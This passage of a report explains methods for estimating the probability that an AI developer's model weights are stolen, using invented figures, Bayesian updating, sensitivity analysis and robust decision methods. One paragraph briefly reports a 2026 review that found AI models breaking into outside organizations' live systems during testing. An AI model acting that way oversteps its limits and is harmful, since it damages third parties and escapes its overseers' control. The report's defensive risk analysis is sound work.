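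The calculation holds the 1.33% and the 20% fixed, but years without a theft also make the highest values in the theft model's own distribution less likely. Allowing for this would lower the model's mean to about 1.05% after five such years and the total to about 1.8%. That extra drop depends on the upper end of a distribution that the developer chose by judgment, so it would be unwise to rely on it to meet the tolerance.

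#### Thefts that nobody notices

A quiet year is one in which nobody noticed a theft. If the developer would notice only half of all thefts, the chance of a quiet year is 90% if the model is wrong and 99.3% if it is right. These chances are close, so a quiet year is weaker evidence that the model is right than it would be if the developer noticed every theft.

| Quiet years (invented example) | Every theft noticed | Half noticed | One in ten noticed |
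|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 1.9% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

If the developer detects only half of all thefts, it needs 12 years without detecting one to pass, instead of six. If it detects only one in ten, which may be realistic for thefts by a state's intelligence agency, even a decade without detecting one hardly changes the estimate.

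Serious events can go unnoticed for a long time. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs of its own models and found three cases in which a model had broken into an outside organization's live systems. It began the review after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). None of the three cases was a theft of weights, and three in 141,006 isn't an estimate of how often thefts occur. But before the review, Anthropic could have said in good faith that it knew of no such break-ins.

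No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have become public by early December 2026. Part of the reason may be that distillation, which imitates a model from its outputs, is easier than theft. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accuse six China-based companies of distillation. If developers block it, some of those using it could turn to theft, and λ would then be higher than in the years without a known theft.

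#### Attackers who improve

The updating also assumes that attackers don't get better. Suppose instead that the theft probability has doubled every year and will reach 1.33% in the coming year if the model is right, or 20% if it is wrong. The past five years were then much safer than the next one, so getting through them without a theft is only weak evidence that the model is right, and the total falls only from 3.2% to 2.9%.

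This assumption looks doubtful now because AI is making attackers more capable. Anthropic said in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool against roughly 30 organizations (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Defenders have the same tools, so the theft probability need not double every year. But a developer that relies on years without a theft from before such tools existed should explain why those years are still evidence about the current risk.

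#### Updating on test attacks

Test attacks can reduce doubt about the model much faster than years without a theft. With one campaign every two years, a theft probability of 20% means that about 45% of campaigns succeed, while the model's 1.33% means that about 2.7% do. A failed test attack is therefore evidence for the model, and two independent failures would bring the total theft probability just below 2%.

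This seems far too easy, because two tests are enough only if they include whatever makes the model wrong. If the model is wrong because of a route that nobody listed, the testers may not know of it either. If each test has a one in five chance of trying that route, and otherwise succeeds as rarely as it would if the model were right, the developer needs 13 failed tests. If the testers work from the developer's own list, they will never try that route, and their failures don't reduce the doubt about unlisted routes.

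### Reasoning from the least favorable prior

All these results depend on the *prior*, the distribution of belief before the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show how strong this dependence is by considering an observer who starts with no idea how often failures occur. After any failure-free period, this observer gives the system a 50% chance of running equally long again without failure. After five years without a theft, the same reasoning gives a 50% chance of a theft in the next five years and a 17% chance in the next one. It would take 49 years without a theft to bring the chance for the next year down to 2%. The example developer reaches about 2% after five years only because it was already 90% confident in a model that gives 1.33%.

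Littlewood and Strigini conclude that strong claims need strong prior beliefs, and that such beliefs need a scientific basis. But a complete prior contains many beliefs that nobody has examined. The example developer's lognormal curve gives an 84% chance that the theft probability is below 2%, and about 40 years without a theft would raise this to 95%. An assessor may accept one point on the curve, such as the 69% chance that the theft probability is at most 1%, but see no reason to accept the rest of it.

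*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only the beliefs that the assessor can defend. As Salako and colleagues describe it, the assessor works as follows:

1. Choose the quantity of interest, such as the confidence that the theft probability is below 2%.
2. Write down the few prior beliefs that the evidence supports.
3. Consider every prior distribution that fits them.
4. Update on the record, and report the result from the prior that gives the worst answer.

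Suppose the assessor accepts only the 69% figure. The worst prior for confidence in the 2% limit then puts 69% of the belief at exactly 1% and the other 31% just above 2%. A year without a theft is almost equally likely at either value, so reaching 95% confidence takes 212 such years, more than the 149 that the simple bound requires.

A conservative method doesn't always require more evidence than the simple bound. In the self-driving example, the simple bound requires 275 million miles. Under the conservative method, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

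#### No prior is worst for every question

The least favorable prior is different if the assessor wants to know the mean theft probability. Putting the doubtful 31% just above 2% would hardly raise the mean. Putting it at 100% would raise the mean most before any evidence comes in, but a single year without a theft rules that value out. After five years without a theft, the mean is highest if the doubtful 31% was put at about 20%, which is high enough to raise the mean noticeably but low enough to still be plausible given the record.

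| Prior that fits the 69% belief (invented) | Confidence in "at most 2%" after five quiet years | Mean after five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Worst for confidence: 31% just above 2% | 70% | 1.3% |
| Worst for the mean: 31% at about 20% | 86% | 3.5% |

Each prior is conservative for its own question and optimistic for the other. An assessor who assumed the prior in the first row was conservative for the mean too would get 1.3% and pass the developer, although the worst-case mean is 3.5%. Before any quiet years, the mistake would be larger, because the first prior would still give 1.3% while the worst-case mean would be 32%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* shows the same error in both directions and describes it as a likely one.

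The developer also needs a much longer record without thefts to satisfy a percentile rule than a rule based on the mean. With the same 69% belief, the worst-case mean falls below 2% after 14 years without a theft, while reaching 95% confidence that the theft probability is within the 2% limit takes 212 years.

Salako's 2025 paper on the chance that software will run without failure compares an ordinary prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, with the worst prior that agrees with it on only three ranges. Supporting a claim such as a 99% chance of handling the next 46 uses correctly takes 4,602 uses without a failure under the ordinary prior, and between about 39,000 and 52,000 under the worst-case priors. So roughly nine-tenths of the evidence required under the worst-case priors is needed because the assessor doesn't trust the details of the ordinary prior.

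Salako also found that for some statements of belief, no later period without failures can make up for a single failure. The example developer's 69% belief is one of these, because it allows the theft probability to be exactly zero for that whole 69%. One theft would rule out zero and leave the least favorable prior with only the other 31%, where nothing limits how high the theft probability might be. No number of later years without a theft would then help. To avoid this, the assessor has to be able to say more at the start, including that the defenses are very good but not perfect.

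Salako calls this kind of conservatism "relative, not absolute". It protects against an optimistic prior but not against a wrong description of the trials. Earlier work cited in the paper found that even small departures from independence can change the results a lot. Attackers learn from each other and developers share suppliers, so for theft, dependence between trials may be a larger source of error than the prior.

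### What recent intrusions add

A few intrusions at AI developers became public in 2026. They show which routes a model of theft risk is likely to leave out. They can't be used to estimate a base rate, because none of the intrusions reached any weights and nobody knows how many similar attempts failed or went unnoticed.

In the clearest case, from October, AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). Chowdhary reports that the agents belonged to Cathedral, a months-old security startup testing Anthropic under the company's program for outside researchers. They got in through ordinary sales, personnel and IT tools, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed limited access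 but said that the agents never reached source code or model weights, and that Cathedral had overstated what the findings meant for national security.

Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). If the test had covered only that software, it would have been recorded as a failed attack and lowered the estimate of *s*. The same testers got in within 12 hours once they tried a different route. Anthropic's monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, which suggests that the monitoring missed the rest.

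In April, outsiders used another company's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only selected organizations could use. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they guessed the model's web address on the day Anthropic announced the program. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that they had the credentials of someone at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and combined these with details from a data breach at Mercor, a recruiting and training startup. They could use the model but did not take its weights, and Anthropic saw no sign that its own systems were affected. Tangermann also mentions an October arrest over the alleged bugging of an executive conference room at OpenAI. The example developer's theft model omits physical routes of this kind.

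The example developer should check whether its own model includes suppliers' software, contractors' accounts and people inside the building. These incidents are a reason to raise the model doubt if it leaves those routes out, but little reason to change the estimate if it includes them. If the developer thinks such incidents are twice as likely to come to light when models like its own are seriously wrong, the odds that its model is wrong double from 1:9 to 2:9. The doubt then rises from 10% to 18%, and the theft probability rises from 3.2% to 4.7%. Undoing that change would take between three and four years without a theft, even if the developer would notice every theft, so adding the missing routes to the model would be quicker.

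## Sensitivity analysis when no probability distribution can be defended

The mean theft probability, the model doubt and the Bayesian updates all need probabilities that the example developer's experts may be unwilling to supply. *Deep uncertainty* is a state in which experts cannot agree on the model or on the probabilities to put into it. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) gives a reason to expect it wherever people learn: nobody can fully predict behavior that depends on a discovery not yet made. The behavior of attackers looking for new software flaws depends on such discoveries.

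A sensitivity analysis looks for changes to the model that alter the verdict, and it doesn't need a probability distribution. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models of climate and the economy, sensitivity analysis is the most common way to deal with deep uncertainty.

### The break-even question

The developer can start by asking what would have to be true for the verdict to change. The theft probability reaches 2% when 1 − exp(−λ*s*) = 0.02, which means λ*s* = 0.0202. The developer's estimate of λ*s* is 0.005, so it passes unless the true product is more than about four times its estimate. Many pairs of values lie exactly on that line:

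| Serious campaigns a year (λ) | Highest *s* that meets the 2% tolerance | Highest chance of copying the weights out, if 10% of attackers reach them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.1% | 81% |
| 0.5 (the estimate) | 4.04% | 40% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 5% |

The next step is to ask informed people which of these values they consider plausible. A security chief may know, for example, that the company detected three serious intrusions last year. It is better to ask people before they see the table, so that they don't adjust their answers to fit the limit.

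Break-even analysis can make some disagreements irrelevant. If one expert thinks *s* is 0.1% and another thinks it is 0.8%, they don't need to resolve the difference as long as both accept that there will be at most two campaigns a year. *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, recommends the method to agencies with serious gaps in their knowledge, though it concedes that the method falls short of a full cost-benefit analysis. For theft, break-even analysis lacks any measure of how plausible the break-even values are.

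The fourfold margin is also a more lenient measure than it looks, because it starts from the median. The developer's mean of 1.33% could rise only by half before reaching the tolerance. Without a distribution, the developer has no mean to compare with the tolerance and loses the allowance the mean makes for very high values. It should therefore not abandon a distribution it can defend just because the break-even figure looks better.

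### One input at a time, then several together

A full sensitivity analysis goes from small changes to large ones:

1. Write down a plausible range for each input, with reasons, before running the model.
2. Move one input at a time across its range.
3. Move several inputs at once.
4. Change the structure of the model.

At each step, the analyst records which changes flip the verdict.

For the first step, the developer can reuse its experts' ranges without claiming to know how likely any value in them is. The ranges were 0.13 to 1.9 campaigns a year, and a 2.6% to 38% chance of success at each of two stages, reaching the weights and copying them out. Drouin and colleagues warn that analysts often just multiply an input by 2, 5 or 10, which is meaningful only if they can justify the factor.

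| Inputs at the top of their range (invented) | Theft probability | Verdict at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | Pass |
| Any one | 1.9% | Pass |
| Any two | 7% | Fail |
| All three | 24% | Fail |

No single input can change the verdict on its own, but much smaller changes to all the inputs together can. The developer fails if every input is just 60% above its estimate, which means 0.8 campaigns a year and a 16% chance at each stage. An analyst who stopped after the second step would miss this and report that the pass is robust.

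*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses geometry to show how much an analyst misses by varying one input at a time. Three inputs, each with a range, form a cube of possible combinations. Moving one input at a time from the center can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points tested this way lie within a sphere that just touches the faces and fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, so the analyst misses more than 99.75% of the combinations. A theft model that gave each of RAND's 38 attack routes its own probability would have at least 38 inputs.

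Their review of highly cited papers found that many analyses have this fault. Modelers like to change one input at a time because they can see at once what caused a change in the result, and because the model is less likely to crash. Saltelli and colleagues consider the practice adequate only for a model proven to be linear. A theft model isn't linear, because it multiplies its inputs.

The corners of the cube may also be more plausible than they look, because a single mistake, such as underestimating the attackers' skill, can make several inputs too low at once. The developer should therefore ask its experts about combinations of values as well as individual inputs.

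The developer has to set the input ranges before seeing the results. Saltelli and colleagues note that an honest analysis can produce an inconveniently wide range of results, and that modelers may respond by adjusting the uncertainty in the inputs until the output looks better. For example, if the developer narrowed each stage's range to 5% to 20%, the theft probability with both stages at the top of their ranges would be 1.98%, just inside the tolerance.

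### Changing the structure of the model

The developer's model assumes that it lists every route, that the two stages are independent, and that attackers stay as good as they are now. Each assumption has a break-even point of its own:

| Change to the model (invented) | When the verdict flips |
|---|---|
| Add an unguarded route with a 30% chance of success | More than 10.5% of campaigns use it |
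| Let a single stolen credential open both stages | More than 3.1% of campaigns start with one |
| Let attackers learn from failed campaigns | Learning makes success more than about four times as likely |
| Let λ*s* double every year | In the third year from now |

The developer should worry most about a credential that opens both stages. If one campaign in 32 starts with such a credential, the developer fails to meet the tolerance even if every other estimate is right. If campaigns also came every year instead of every two years, about one in 100 would be enough. Attackers who learn are also a concern, because half of the experts believe in a version of this learning that makes theft four times as likely, which leaves almost no room for error in the other estimates.

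Analysts can't test every possible change, so Drouin and colleagues describe a quick way to discard the unimportant ones. The analyst sets one element's probability of failure to 1, the worst case, and checks whether the total goes over the limit. Suppose 1% of the example developer's campaigns use a planted device. If all of those succeeded, *s* would rise to 2% and the theft probability to 1%, so the developer doesn't need to study planted devices further for this verdict.

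This works only for one element at a time. If there were four such minor routes and all four always succeeded, the theft probability would be 2.4%. Drouin and colleagues require analysts to test related uncertainties as a group, because the uncertainties' joint effect can be larger than the sum of their separate effects.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) samples different structures for models of climate and the economy without assigning them probabilities. The developer could do the same on a small scale by running its full range of inputs through each structure in the table.

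### Robust decision making

A sensitivity analysis shows where one plan fails. *Robust decision making* (RDM) uses the same kind of calculation to compare plans and improve them. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as using computers to make better decisions instead of better predictions. The analyst tests each plan against many possible futures, looks for what the failures have in common, revises the plan to deal with them, and tests it again.

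Suppose that the developer lets each of its three inputs be a quarter, half, one, two or four times its estimate. That gives 125 scenarios, and its present defenses fail in 20 of them. In all 20, at least two inputs are at least twice their estimates. The developer then tries two improvements:

| Plan (invented) | Theft probability at the best estimates | Scenarios over 2%, out of 125 |
|---|---|---|
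| Present defenses | 0.5% | 20 |
| Better access control, which halves the chance of reaching the weights | 0.25% | 10 |
| A strict limit on outgoing data, which keeps the chance of copying them at 5% or less | 0.25% | 4 |

The two improvements look equally good at the best estimates, but the data limit is more robust because it still works if the developer was badly wrong about the second stage. It fails only if there are two campaigns a year and attackers have a 40% chance of reaching the weights, so the developer knows what to work on next.

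Failing in 20 of 125 scenarios doesn't mean a 16% chance of being over the tolerance, because nobody has claimed the scenarios are equally likely. The developer could change that percentage by adding more scenarios with few campaigns.

#### Rules for choosing a plan

One can choose the option that meets the tolerance in the most scenarios, but this doesn't account for how bad the failures are. Two other rules use the size of the losses. *Max-min* selects the option with the best worst case. *Min-max regret* is based on each option's regret in a scenario, which is how much worse it turns out than the best option for that scenario, and selects the option whose largest regret is smallest.

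Max-min and min-max regret can favor different choices. In the earlier example with invented figures, running the AI model for another year is worth $200 million and a theft costs $10 billion. A developer that has installed the data limit must decide whether to run the model or shut it down and delete the weights. In the worst of the 125 scenarios, the theft probability is 3.9%, so running the model has an expected net loss of $192 million. Shutting it down has no loss, so max-min favors shutting down. But if theft is very unlikely, shutting down gives up about $199 million. The largest regret is therefore $192 million for running the model and about $199 million for shutting it down, so min-max regret favors running it.

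*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* finds that max-min is often too conservative. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* adds that eliminating the worst case can be costly, give up large benefits, or create other uncertain risks. For example, if hospitals depend on the developer's model, shutting it down could harm patients.

Min-max regret isn't neutral either, because it also depends on the most extreme scenarios the analyst included. If the developer allowed for four campaigns a year instead of two, the largest regret from running the model would rise to about $570 million and the rule would favor shutting down. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, wants experts, decision-makers and the public to deliberate together about choices like which extremes to include.

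#### Uses in AI risk so far

Work on AI has mostly proposed these methods or dealt with parts of them, and no one seems to have published a robust decision analysis of weight theft. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that do well in nearly all of them, instead of preparing for the few most likely.

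A computer can generate scenarios only from the inputs and structures people give it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main limit on current analysis of AI catastrophes, because analysts haven't anticipated many of the possible events and tend to infer future risks only from past ones. The paper proposes systematically inventing and refining catastrophic scenarios alongside quantitative work. For theft, a group could write detailed stories of how someone took the weights, and analysts could then check whether the theft model can represent each one. A story it can't represent points to a missing route or link between stages.

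*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that deep uncertainty calls for regulators who can act early and respond quickly when conditions change. Break-even values are useful for this. A developer whose verdict changes at two campaigns a year can agree in advance to repeat the comparison if it detects a second serious campaign within twelve months.

### Info-gap theory

Ben-Haim's *info-gap theory* is a method for finding how wrong an estimate can be before the requirement fails. *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (2011), which applies it to pollution cleanup, lists three ingredients: a model of the system, a description of the uncertainty, and a performance goal. The example developer already has the theft model and the performance goal, which is the 2% tolerance. To describe the uncertainty, it can let each of the three inputs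 be wrong by up to a fraction *h* of its estimate. A larger *h* allows all the input values that a smaller *h* allows, plus others.

The robustness of a plan is the largest *h* at which every allowed combination still meets the requirement. For the developer, the worst combination is the one in which all three inputs are too low by the full fraction, so

0.005 × (1 + *h*)³ = 0.0202, which gives *h* = 0.59

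The developer meets the tolerance as long as none of its inputs is more than 59% too low. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of such errors.

The decision rule is to choose the plan with the highest robustness, which may not be the one with the best estimate, especially when one plan is new. Suppose the developer could move its weights to a new kind of server. It estimates that an attacker would have a 4% chance of copying the weights out of the new servers, compared with 10% for the present ones, so the move would lower the theft probability from 0.5% to 0.2%. But the developer has little experience with the new servers, so it assumes that the error in the 4% could be six times as large as the errors in its other inputs.

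| Tolerance | Error that the present servers can withstand (invented) | Error that the new servers can withstand (invented) | More robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 59% | 54% | Present servers |
| 1% | 26% | 32% | New servers |

At a 2% tolerance, the familiar servers are good enough and their risk is better understood. At 1%, their margin is too small, so the more promising but less certain servers are more robust. Ben-Haim calls this kind of choice an innovation dilemma and concludes that the right answer depends on what the decision-maker needs. The developer's result is sensitive to the assumed error in the 4%, though. If that error could be only five times as large, the two kinds of server would be about equally robust at 2%, and the developer may have no good reason to prefer six to five.

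Ben-Haim distinguishes info-gap theory from worst-case analysis, which requires the analyst to identify a meaningful worst case. Info-gap is for situations in which nobody can say how large the error might be. However, *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) shows that, for a fixed *h* and under mild conditions, the info-gap choice is the same as a worst-case choice.

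#### Whether info-gap explores too little

Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, objects that info-gap theory measures only local robustness, meaning how far one can move from the estimate before something goes wrong. He argues that this makes it "utterly unsuitable" when the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast, which are the conditions in which people turn to info-gap.

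If the example developer's experts had given their single most likely values instead of their medians, the estimates would have been 0.26 campaigns a year and 5.2% for each stage. All three inputs could then rise by about 206% before the developer failed to meet the tolerance, compared with 59% from the medians. The developer would look far more robust, although the experts' beliefs and its defenses would be the same.

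Ben-Haim replies that the theory starts from the analyst's model because that is the information available, and that this doesn't make the theory local. The analyst can be confident over a wide range of possibilities if the plan can withstand very large errors, but only near the estimate if it can withstand only small ones. The analyst has to judge whether the plan's robustness is large.

This is a good answer when the robustness is very large. If the developer could withstand errors of a factor of 100 in every input, a poor estimate would hardly matter. But a robustness of 59% is not large when the experts' ranges extend to almost four times the estimates. An analyst can only know this by asking what size of error is plausible, so info-gap analysis ends with the same question as break-even analysis.

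The reply also doesn't solve the problem of a low starting estimate. A simple remedy is to report the values at which the plan fails instead of their distance from the estimate. The developer fails at the same point, 0.8 campaigns a year and a 16% chance at each stage, whether the analyst starts from the medians or the most likely values. Readers can judge those numbers without knowing which starting point the analyst used. Readers would still miss the stolen credential, because changing the three inputs can't reveal a link between the stages that the model doesn't include.

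### When more study is worth buying

If the developer isn't sure that the theft probability meets the tolerance, it can pay for more information. For this comparison, a study is worth buying only if its result could change the verdict. Drouin and colleagues apply a similar test in nuclear safety, where an uncertainty counts as "key" only if it could push the result to or past the limit.

A developer should first study the input whose range could change whether the theft probability meets the tolerance, which may not be the input with the widest range. Suppose, in a variation on the example, that λ could be anywhere between 0.01 and 1, and the chance of copying the weights out between 10% and 50%. With the other inputs at their estimates, even the highest λ gives a theft probability of 1%, so the developer meets the tolerance whatever a study of λ finds. A 50% chance of copying gives 2.5%,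 which exceeds the tolerance. The developer should therefore study the copying stage first, although the range for λ is 20 times wider in proportion. It should then check the two inputs together, because raising λ to one campaign a year would lower the break-even chance of copying from 40% to 20%.

A developer can also work out a break-even point for a review of the risk. Suppose a review of the copying stage costs $5 million, and the developer would run the model without it. If the review showed that the true theft probability was 5%, the developer would shut the model down, avoiding an expected loss of $500 million but giving up the $200 million benefit, for a net gain of $300 million. The review is worth buying if the chance of such a finding is above 5/300, or 1 in 60. The experts may agree that the chance is higher than that even if they can't agree on a distribution.

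The figure is different for a developer that would otherwise shut the model down. If the review showed that the theft probability was only 0.5%, the developer could run the model for a net gain of $150 million, so the chance of that finding would have to be above 1 in 30.

The study also has to be good enough to settle the question. One more failed test attack would rarely turn a fail into a pass, so a developer that already passes would run another mainly because it might succeed and expose a weakness. The developer could learn more from a review of who holds administrator credentials, since the verdict changes if about 3% of campaigns start with an administrator credential that opens both stages.

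Removing an uncertainty is sometimes easier than studying it. If the developer requires a second person to approve every large transfer, a single stolen credential can no longer get an attacker through both stages, so the developer doesn't need to find out how many attackers have one.

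## How much conservatism is warranted, and how to reach a verdict

The example developer passes under two of the six main rules and fails under four:

| Rule | Figure compared with 2% (invented) | Multiple of the mean | Verdict | What a person who uses the rule accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5% | 0.4 | Pass | A wrong pass is no worse than a wrong fail |
| Modeled mean | 1.33% | 1 | Pass | The distribution is right and leaves nothing out |
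| Mean with 10% model doubt | 3.2% | 2.4 | Fail | If the model is seriously wrong, the chance of theft is 20% |
| 95th percentile | 5% | 3.75 | Fail | A wrong pass is as bad as 19 wrong fails |
| Mean times a safety factor of 5 | 6.65% | 5 | Fail | The model misses four times as much risk as it counts |
| Worst-case mean | 9.75% | 7.3 | Fail | Nothing is known beyond 95% confidence in a bound of 5% |

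Expressing each rule as a multiple of the mean makes the rules comparable. The developer passes under any rule that multiplies its mean by 1.5 or less, so its verdict depends on whether a larger multiple is justified.

The mean, the mean with model doubt and the mean times 5 are all estimates of the chance of a theft this year. The mean adds nothing for risk that the model misses, the mean with model doubt adds 1.9 percentage points, and the mean times 5 adds 5.3 points. Better evidence about missed risk would help to choose among these three estimates, but not to decide whether to use either the 95th percentile, which is a bound, or the worst-case mean, which is the highest average that fits a single statement of confidence.

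### Corrections that cover the same doubt

Several corrections allow for the same error under different names:

| Doubt | Corrections that allow for it |
|---|---|
| Routes that nobody listed | Safety factor; model doubt; a tolerance lowered for this reason |
| Listed routes whose risk the experts underrate | Safety factor; a wider distribution |
| Inputs that nobody knows precisely | Averaging over the distribution; a high percentile |
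| A model that is wrong altogether | Model doubt; worst-case mean |
| Theft that does severe or permanent harm | A lower tolerance; a high percentile |

A developer that applies two corrections from the same row at full strength counts that doubt twice. If the factor of 5 covers missed and underrated routes, and the 10% doubt covers only serious mistakes in the simulation, the developer can use both, but the factor applies only to the modeled part:

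0.9 × 6.65% + 0.1 × 20% = 8.0%

Multiplying the whole 3.2% by 5 would give 16%. That amounts to assuming theft is certain whenever the model is wrong, which nobody had claimed.

### What stacking costs

A regulator might take the 95th percentile because the inputs are uncertain, then multiply it by 5 because the model is incomplete, which gives 25%. To meet a 2% tolerance, the developer would need a 95th percentile of 0.4% and, with the same spread, a median of 0.04%. At one campaign every two years, that median means 1 success in 1,250 campaigns. The modeled mean would be 0.11%, so the stated 2% tolerance would in practice be a limit of about 0.1%. A regulator may have good reasons to want a limit of 0.1%, but it should then state and defend that limit.

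Stacking is harder to notice inside the theft model. Suppose a cautious analyst sets each of the developer's three inputs (the number of campaigns, the chance of reaching the weights and the chance of copying them out) at its 95th percentile. The product is 0.27 thefts a year. If the inputs are independent and equally uncertain, this is about the 99.8th percentile of the product, not the 95th.

Multiplying the three inputs adds their logarithms. Each logarithm is 1.645 standard deviations above its middle value, so together they move the sum up by 4.93 times the standard deviation of one input. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 times that of one input. The result is therefore 4.93 / √3, or 2.85, standard deviations above the middle, and the chance of a higher value is about 1 in 450. With two inputs the result would be at the 99th percentile,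 and with ten the chance of a higher value would be about 1 in 10 million.

*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) outlines how to calculate this effect, also called "creeping safety". Its size depends on the number of inputs, how uncertain each is relative to the others, and the percentile the analyst picks. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) quantifies it by dividing the result from cautious inputs by the true value at the same percentile. For the example developer, that is 27% / 5%, or 5.4. The analyst has added a safety factor of 5.4 to the 95th percentile without disclosing it, and perhaps without knowing it. If a colleague then applied the official factor of 5, the result would be 1.35 thefts a year.

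Cautious inputs compounded dramatically in some of the cases Cullen examined and much less in others. They don't compound at all if one unknown drives every input. If the developer is unsure of all three inputs only because it doesn't know how capable and determined its attackers are, the inputs will all be high together, and 0.27 is the 95th percentile. Some of the uncertainty about theft is probably shared like this, which would put 0.27 between the 95th and 99.8th percentiles.

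### The dispute over cautious estimates in environmental regulation

US regulators have argued about stacking cautious assumptions since at least the 1980s, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made one at nearly every step of estimating a chemical's cancer risk. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that this inflated the estimates and, more importantly, did so unevenly.

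If a risk estimate is the product of five independent factors, an analyst who doubles each one gets a risk 32 times too high. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, researchers tried two plausible values for each of three factors, and the highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Nobody could tell which estimate was right, but the standard procedure would always have picked one at the top of the range.

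Overestimating some risks more than others can reverse their ranking. In one example, chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but analysts overestimate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, so a regulator will control the less dangerous chemical first.

A real example is the EPA's 1985 decision to cut the amount of lead in gasoline, which critics said would increase emissions of benzene, a carcinogen. The EPA had extrapolated benzene's risk from workers exposed to concentrations more than 1,000 times higher than those in ordinary air. For lead, it counted only effects documented near current exposure levels, and for heart disease only those in white men aged 40 to 59. The comparison therefore overstated benzene's risk relative to lead's. The EPA still cut the lead, partly because even the inflated estimate for benzene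 from service stations was under four cancer cases a year, against possibly 5,000 deaths a year from lead.

Later data support the same conclusion. *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins, 1997) recalculated the risk at 141 hazardous waste sites. The EPA's cautious values for contamination, length of exposure and amount swallowed gave risks 27 times those from mean values, the same increase as tripling each of three inputs. With mean values, more than 40% of the sites that required cleanup would have moved into the range where cleanup was discretionary. The choice of inputs therefore mattered a great deal, but the lower figures weren't necessarily correct, because both calculations could have left out the same exposures.

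Finkel makes that reply to the critics in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, adapted from a 1989 law-journal paper. Risk assessments often ignored indirect exposure, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower, and treated all people as equally susceptible. Finkel also cites comparisons with real outcomes. One research group found that, for about two dozen substances with usable data on both animals and people, the cautious method of extrapolating from animals agreed fairly well, on average, with cancer rates in people.

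In another of Finkel's examples, the EPA lowered its estimate of the potency of methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of 9. Government researchers then analyzed the uncertainty and found that if the EPA wanted a 95th percentile, it might well have raised the estimate by a factor of 1.5 instead.

Finkel also argues that a high percentile may be no higher than the mean. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the mean level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 units, but only about one home in five exceeded that level. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, which one member of an expert committee wrote for those who favored caution, gives a more extreme example. If the standard error is a factor of 25 in either direction, the mean of a lognormal distribution is almost the same as its 95th percentile, so a rule that uses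 the 95th percentile looks very cautious but is hardly more cautious than one that uses the mean.

This argument doesn't justify using the 95th percentile for theft. Even with a standard error of a factor of 4, the example developer's 95th percentile is 3.75 times its mean. More uncertainty wouldn't make the two equal, because a probability can't exceed 100%. For example, with a median of 0.5% and a standard error of a factor of 25, the exponential formula gives a mean of about 9% and a 95th percentile of 63%.

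The same appendix gives a better argument against generic safety factors, which is that multiplying a central estimate by a fixed number produces haphazard decisions, some far too cautious and some not cautious enough. Suppose a regulator multiplied every developer's median by 5, so that a median of 0.5% always became 2.5%. For a developer whose 95th percentile is 2%, that is 3.5 times the mean. For one whose 95th percentile is about 40%, the mean is about 6%, so 2.5% is less than half of it. Applying the factor to the mean avoids this problem, although the amount of missed risk will still differ between developers.

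The expert committee could not agree on whether to recommend caution as a principle, and according to the appendix, the dispute over the evidence is far from resolved. Both sides may be right about the facts, since cautious inputs can roughly offset omitted exposures on average. For any single chemical, though, whether they offset each other is a matter of chance, which is a problem when comparing two chemicals. The two sides are also closer on the remedy than their rhetoric suggests. Both want scientists to report a range of estimates with the likelihood of each. Nichols and Zeckhauser want policymakers to use the mean, while Finkel would let them choose openly how cautious to be.

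#### What carries over to an attacker

We can't tell from the cancer data whether theft estimates are too high or too low. Finkel could compare predictions with human cases for two dozen substances, but nobody has a comparable set of thefts. The arguments on both sides still apply to theft, and both are stronger because it involves an intelligent attacker.

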